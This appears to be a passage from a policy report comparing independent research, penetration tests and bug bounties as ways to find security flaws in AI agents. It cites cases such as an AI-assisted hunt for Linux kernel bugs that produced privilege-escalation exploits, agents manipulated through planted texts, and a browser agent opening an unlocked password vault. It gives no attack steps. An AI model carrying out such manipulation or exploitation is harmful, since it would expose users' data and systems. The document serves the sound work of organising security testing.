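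AI-generated findings can be very good if someone checks them before sending them. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how a Microsoft laboratory used an AI system to look for flaws in the Linux kernel. The team sent 59 reports to the Linux developers, which led to 33 CVEs and 38 accepted fixes. It also built eight working attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. Microsoft had the resources to confirm findings before reporting them. Someone who hopes for a $500 reward has much less reason to check, and loses almost nothing by submitting a guess.

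Developers could shift some of the work of checking reports back to the finder by requiring a demonstration, or by limiting new participants to a few reports at a time. They could also invite known researchers for a short period. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an event in Mexico City that covered AI, Android and cloud products and produced 107 reports and $566,000 in rewards, or about $5,300 per report. Such events avoid most low-quality reports but exclude researchers the developer has not heard of.

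### The three arrangements side by side

The table describes the usual form of each arrangement. Real programmes often mix them.

| | Independent research | Penetration test | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target | The outside firm | The client, in the contract | The developer sets the limits, and testers choose within them |
| Who pays | The firm, from investment or sales of its own products | The developer or deployer, whatever the testers find | The developer, normally only for the first valid report |
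| What access testers get | A customer's account, and the code if it is public | Whatever the client grants, including source code, logs and unreleased versions | Usually a customer's account, sometimes more for invited testers |
| Who may publish | The firm, within the law and any terms it has accepted | Usually the client | The finder, usually after the developer agrees |
| What it is likely to miss | Little-known products, causes visible only from inside, and failed attacks that nobody reports | Anything outside the scope or changed after the test | Excluded flaws, unreliable attacks, and long projects that may earn nothing |

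### Flaws that need inside access or many trials

A penetration test is the best choice when answering a security question requires information that outsiders lack, such as the developer's logs. Testers can also examine a product before any customer uses it, when changing a permission still takes little work.

Commissioned testing also suits attacks that work only some of the time, because a client can pay for the hundreds of trials needed to tell whether an attack succeeds in 1% or 10% of sessions. A bounty hunter has no reason to continue after qualifying for the reward, and a firm looking for publicity needs only a convincing demonstration.

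A company that deploys an agent can also use a penetration test, because its own settings may be unsafe even if the agent is sound. For example, a bank might let every employee search its personnel files through an assistant. Microsoft's bounty would not normally pay anyone to find that mistake, and few outside firms could legally look for it, but the bank can hire testers to work with its own accounts and data.

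One objection to tests paid for by the developer is that the developer controls too much and the testing firm wants to be hired again. The developer can truthfully advertise that outsiders tested its agent without revealing that the contract excluded the agent's most dangerous tool. Publishing the scope, the number of attempts and the retest results would answer much of this objection. The developer could still keep private the texts that testers planted to manipulate the agent, which an attacker would want most.

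### Clear errors in products that change often

Bounties work best for flaws that one person can find in reasonable time and an engineer can confirm quickly. For example, one demonstration was enough to prove Manifold's forged click. A programme that is always open also covers the weeks after an update, when the product has changed since its last penetration test. It brings in people with different habits and skills, which matters for an agent that reads many kinds of material and uses many tools.

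Bounty payments encourage finders to submit quickly, before someone else reports the same flaw, and to choose flaws that certainly qualify. Aim's work on Copilot, by contrast, took three months. If one researcher costs an employer $15,000 a month, that much time would cost $45,000, more than Microsoft's usual maximum of $30,000, and someone else might still report the flaw first. Raising the maximum would help a little, but it would also attract more speculative reports, so a developer would have to raise the standard of proof at the same time.

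Besides money, a finding can earn a researcher recognition, as some defenders of bounties would point out, but only if the researcher may publish it. A programme that pays little and forbids publication removes both incentives to do difficult work.

### Long chains and weaknesses that several companies share

Independent firms have found most of the complicated attacks described here, and their finances help explain why. Aim could spend three months on Copilot without relying on a bounty to cover the cost, because the result advertised Aim's own product. A firm that chooses its own target can also follow an attack from one company's product into another's. Separate tests commissioned by Perplexity for Comet and by 1Password for its extension might not have covered what happens when Comet's agent opens an unlocked vault.

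Independence matters most when a developer does not regard the behaviour as a flaw. Anthropic would have had little reason to hire OX Security to criticise a design it considered correct, and a bounty programme could have closed the report as expected behaviour. As an independent firm, OX could take its case to the public and to the projects that used the design. Whether or not its proposed remedy was right, users of those projects learned about a danger they probably would not have heard about through a penetration test or a bug bounty.

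Critics reply that the same freedom lets the firms choose targets for publicity, report only their successes and test on people who never agreed to it, as AIR did. Varonis and Zenity both drew attention by attacking products from the best-known companies in the field. An obscure booking assistant with access to a hotel's guest records offers a firm much less publicity, and its developer may have no bug bounty, no money for a penetration test and no channel for reports. For such products, the most useful outside work may be a survey like the one of 63 email agents. That kind of survey needs a sponsor that does not depend on publicity, such as a university or a public agency.
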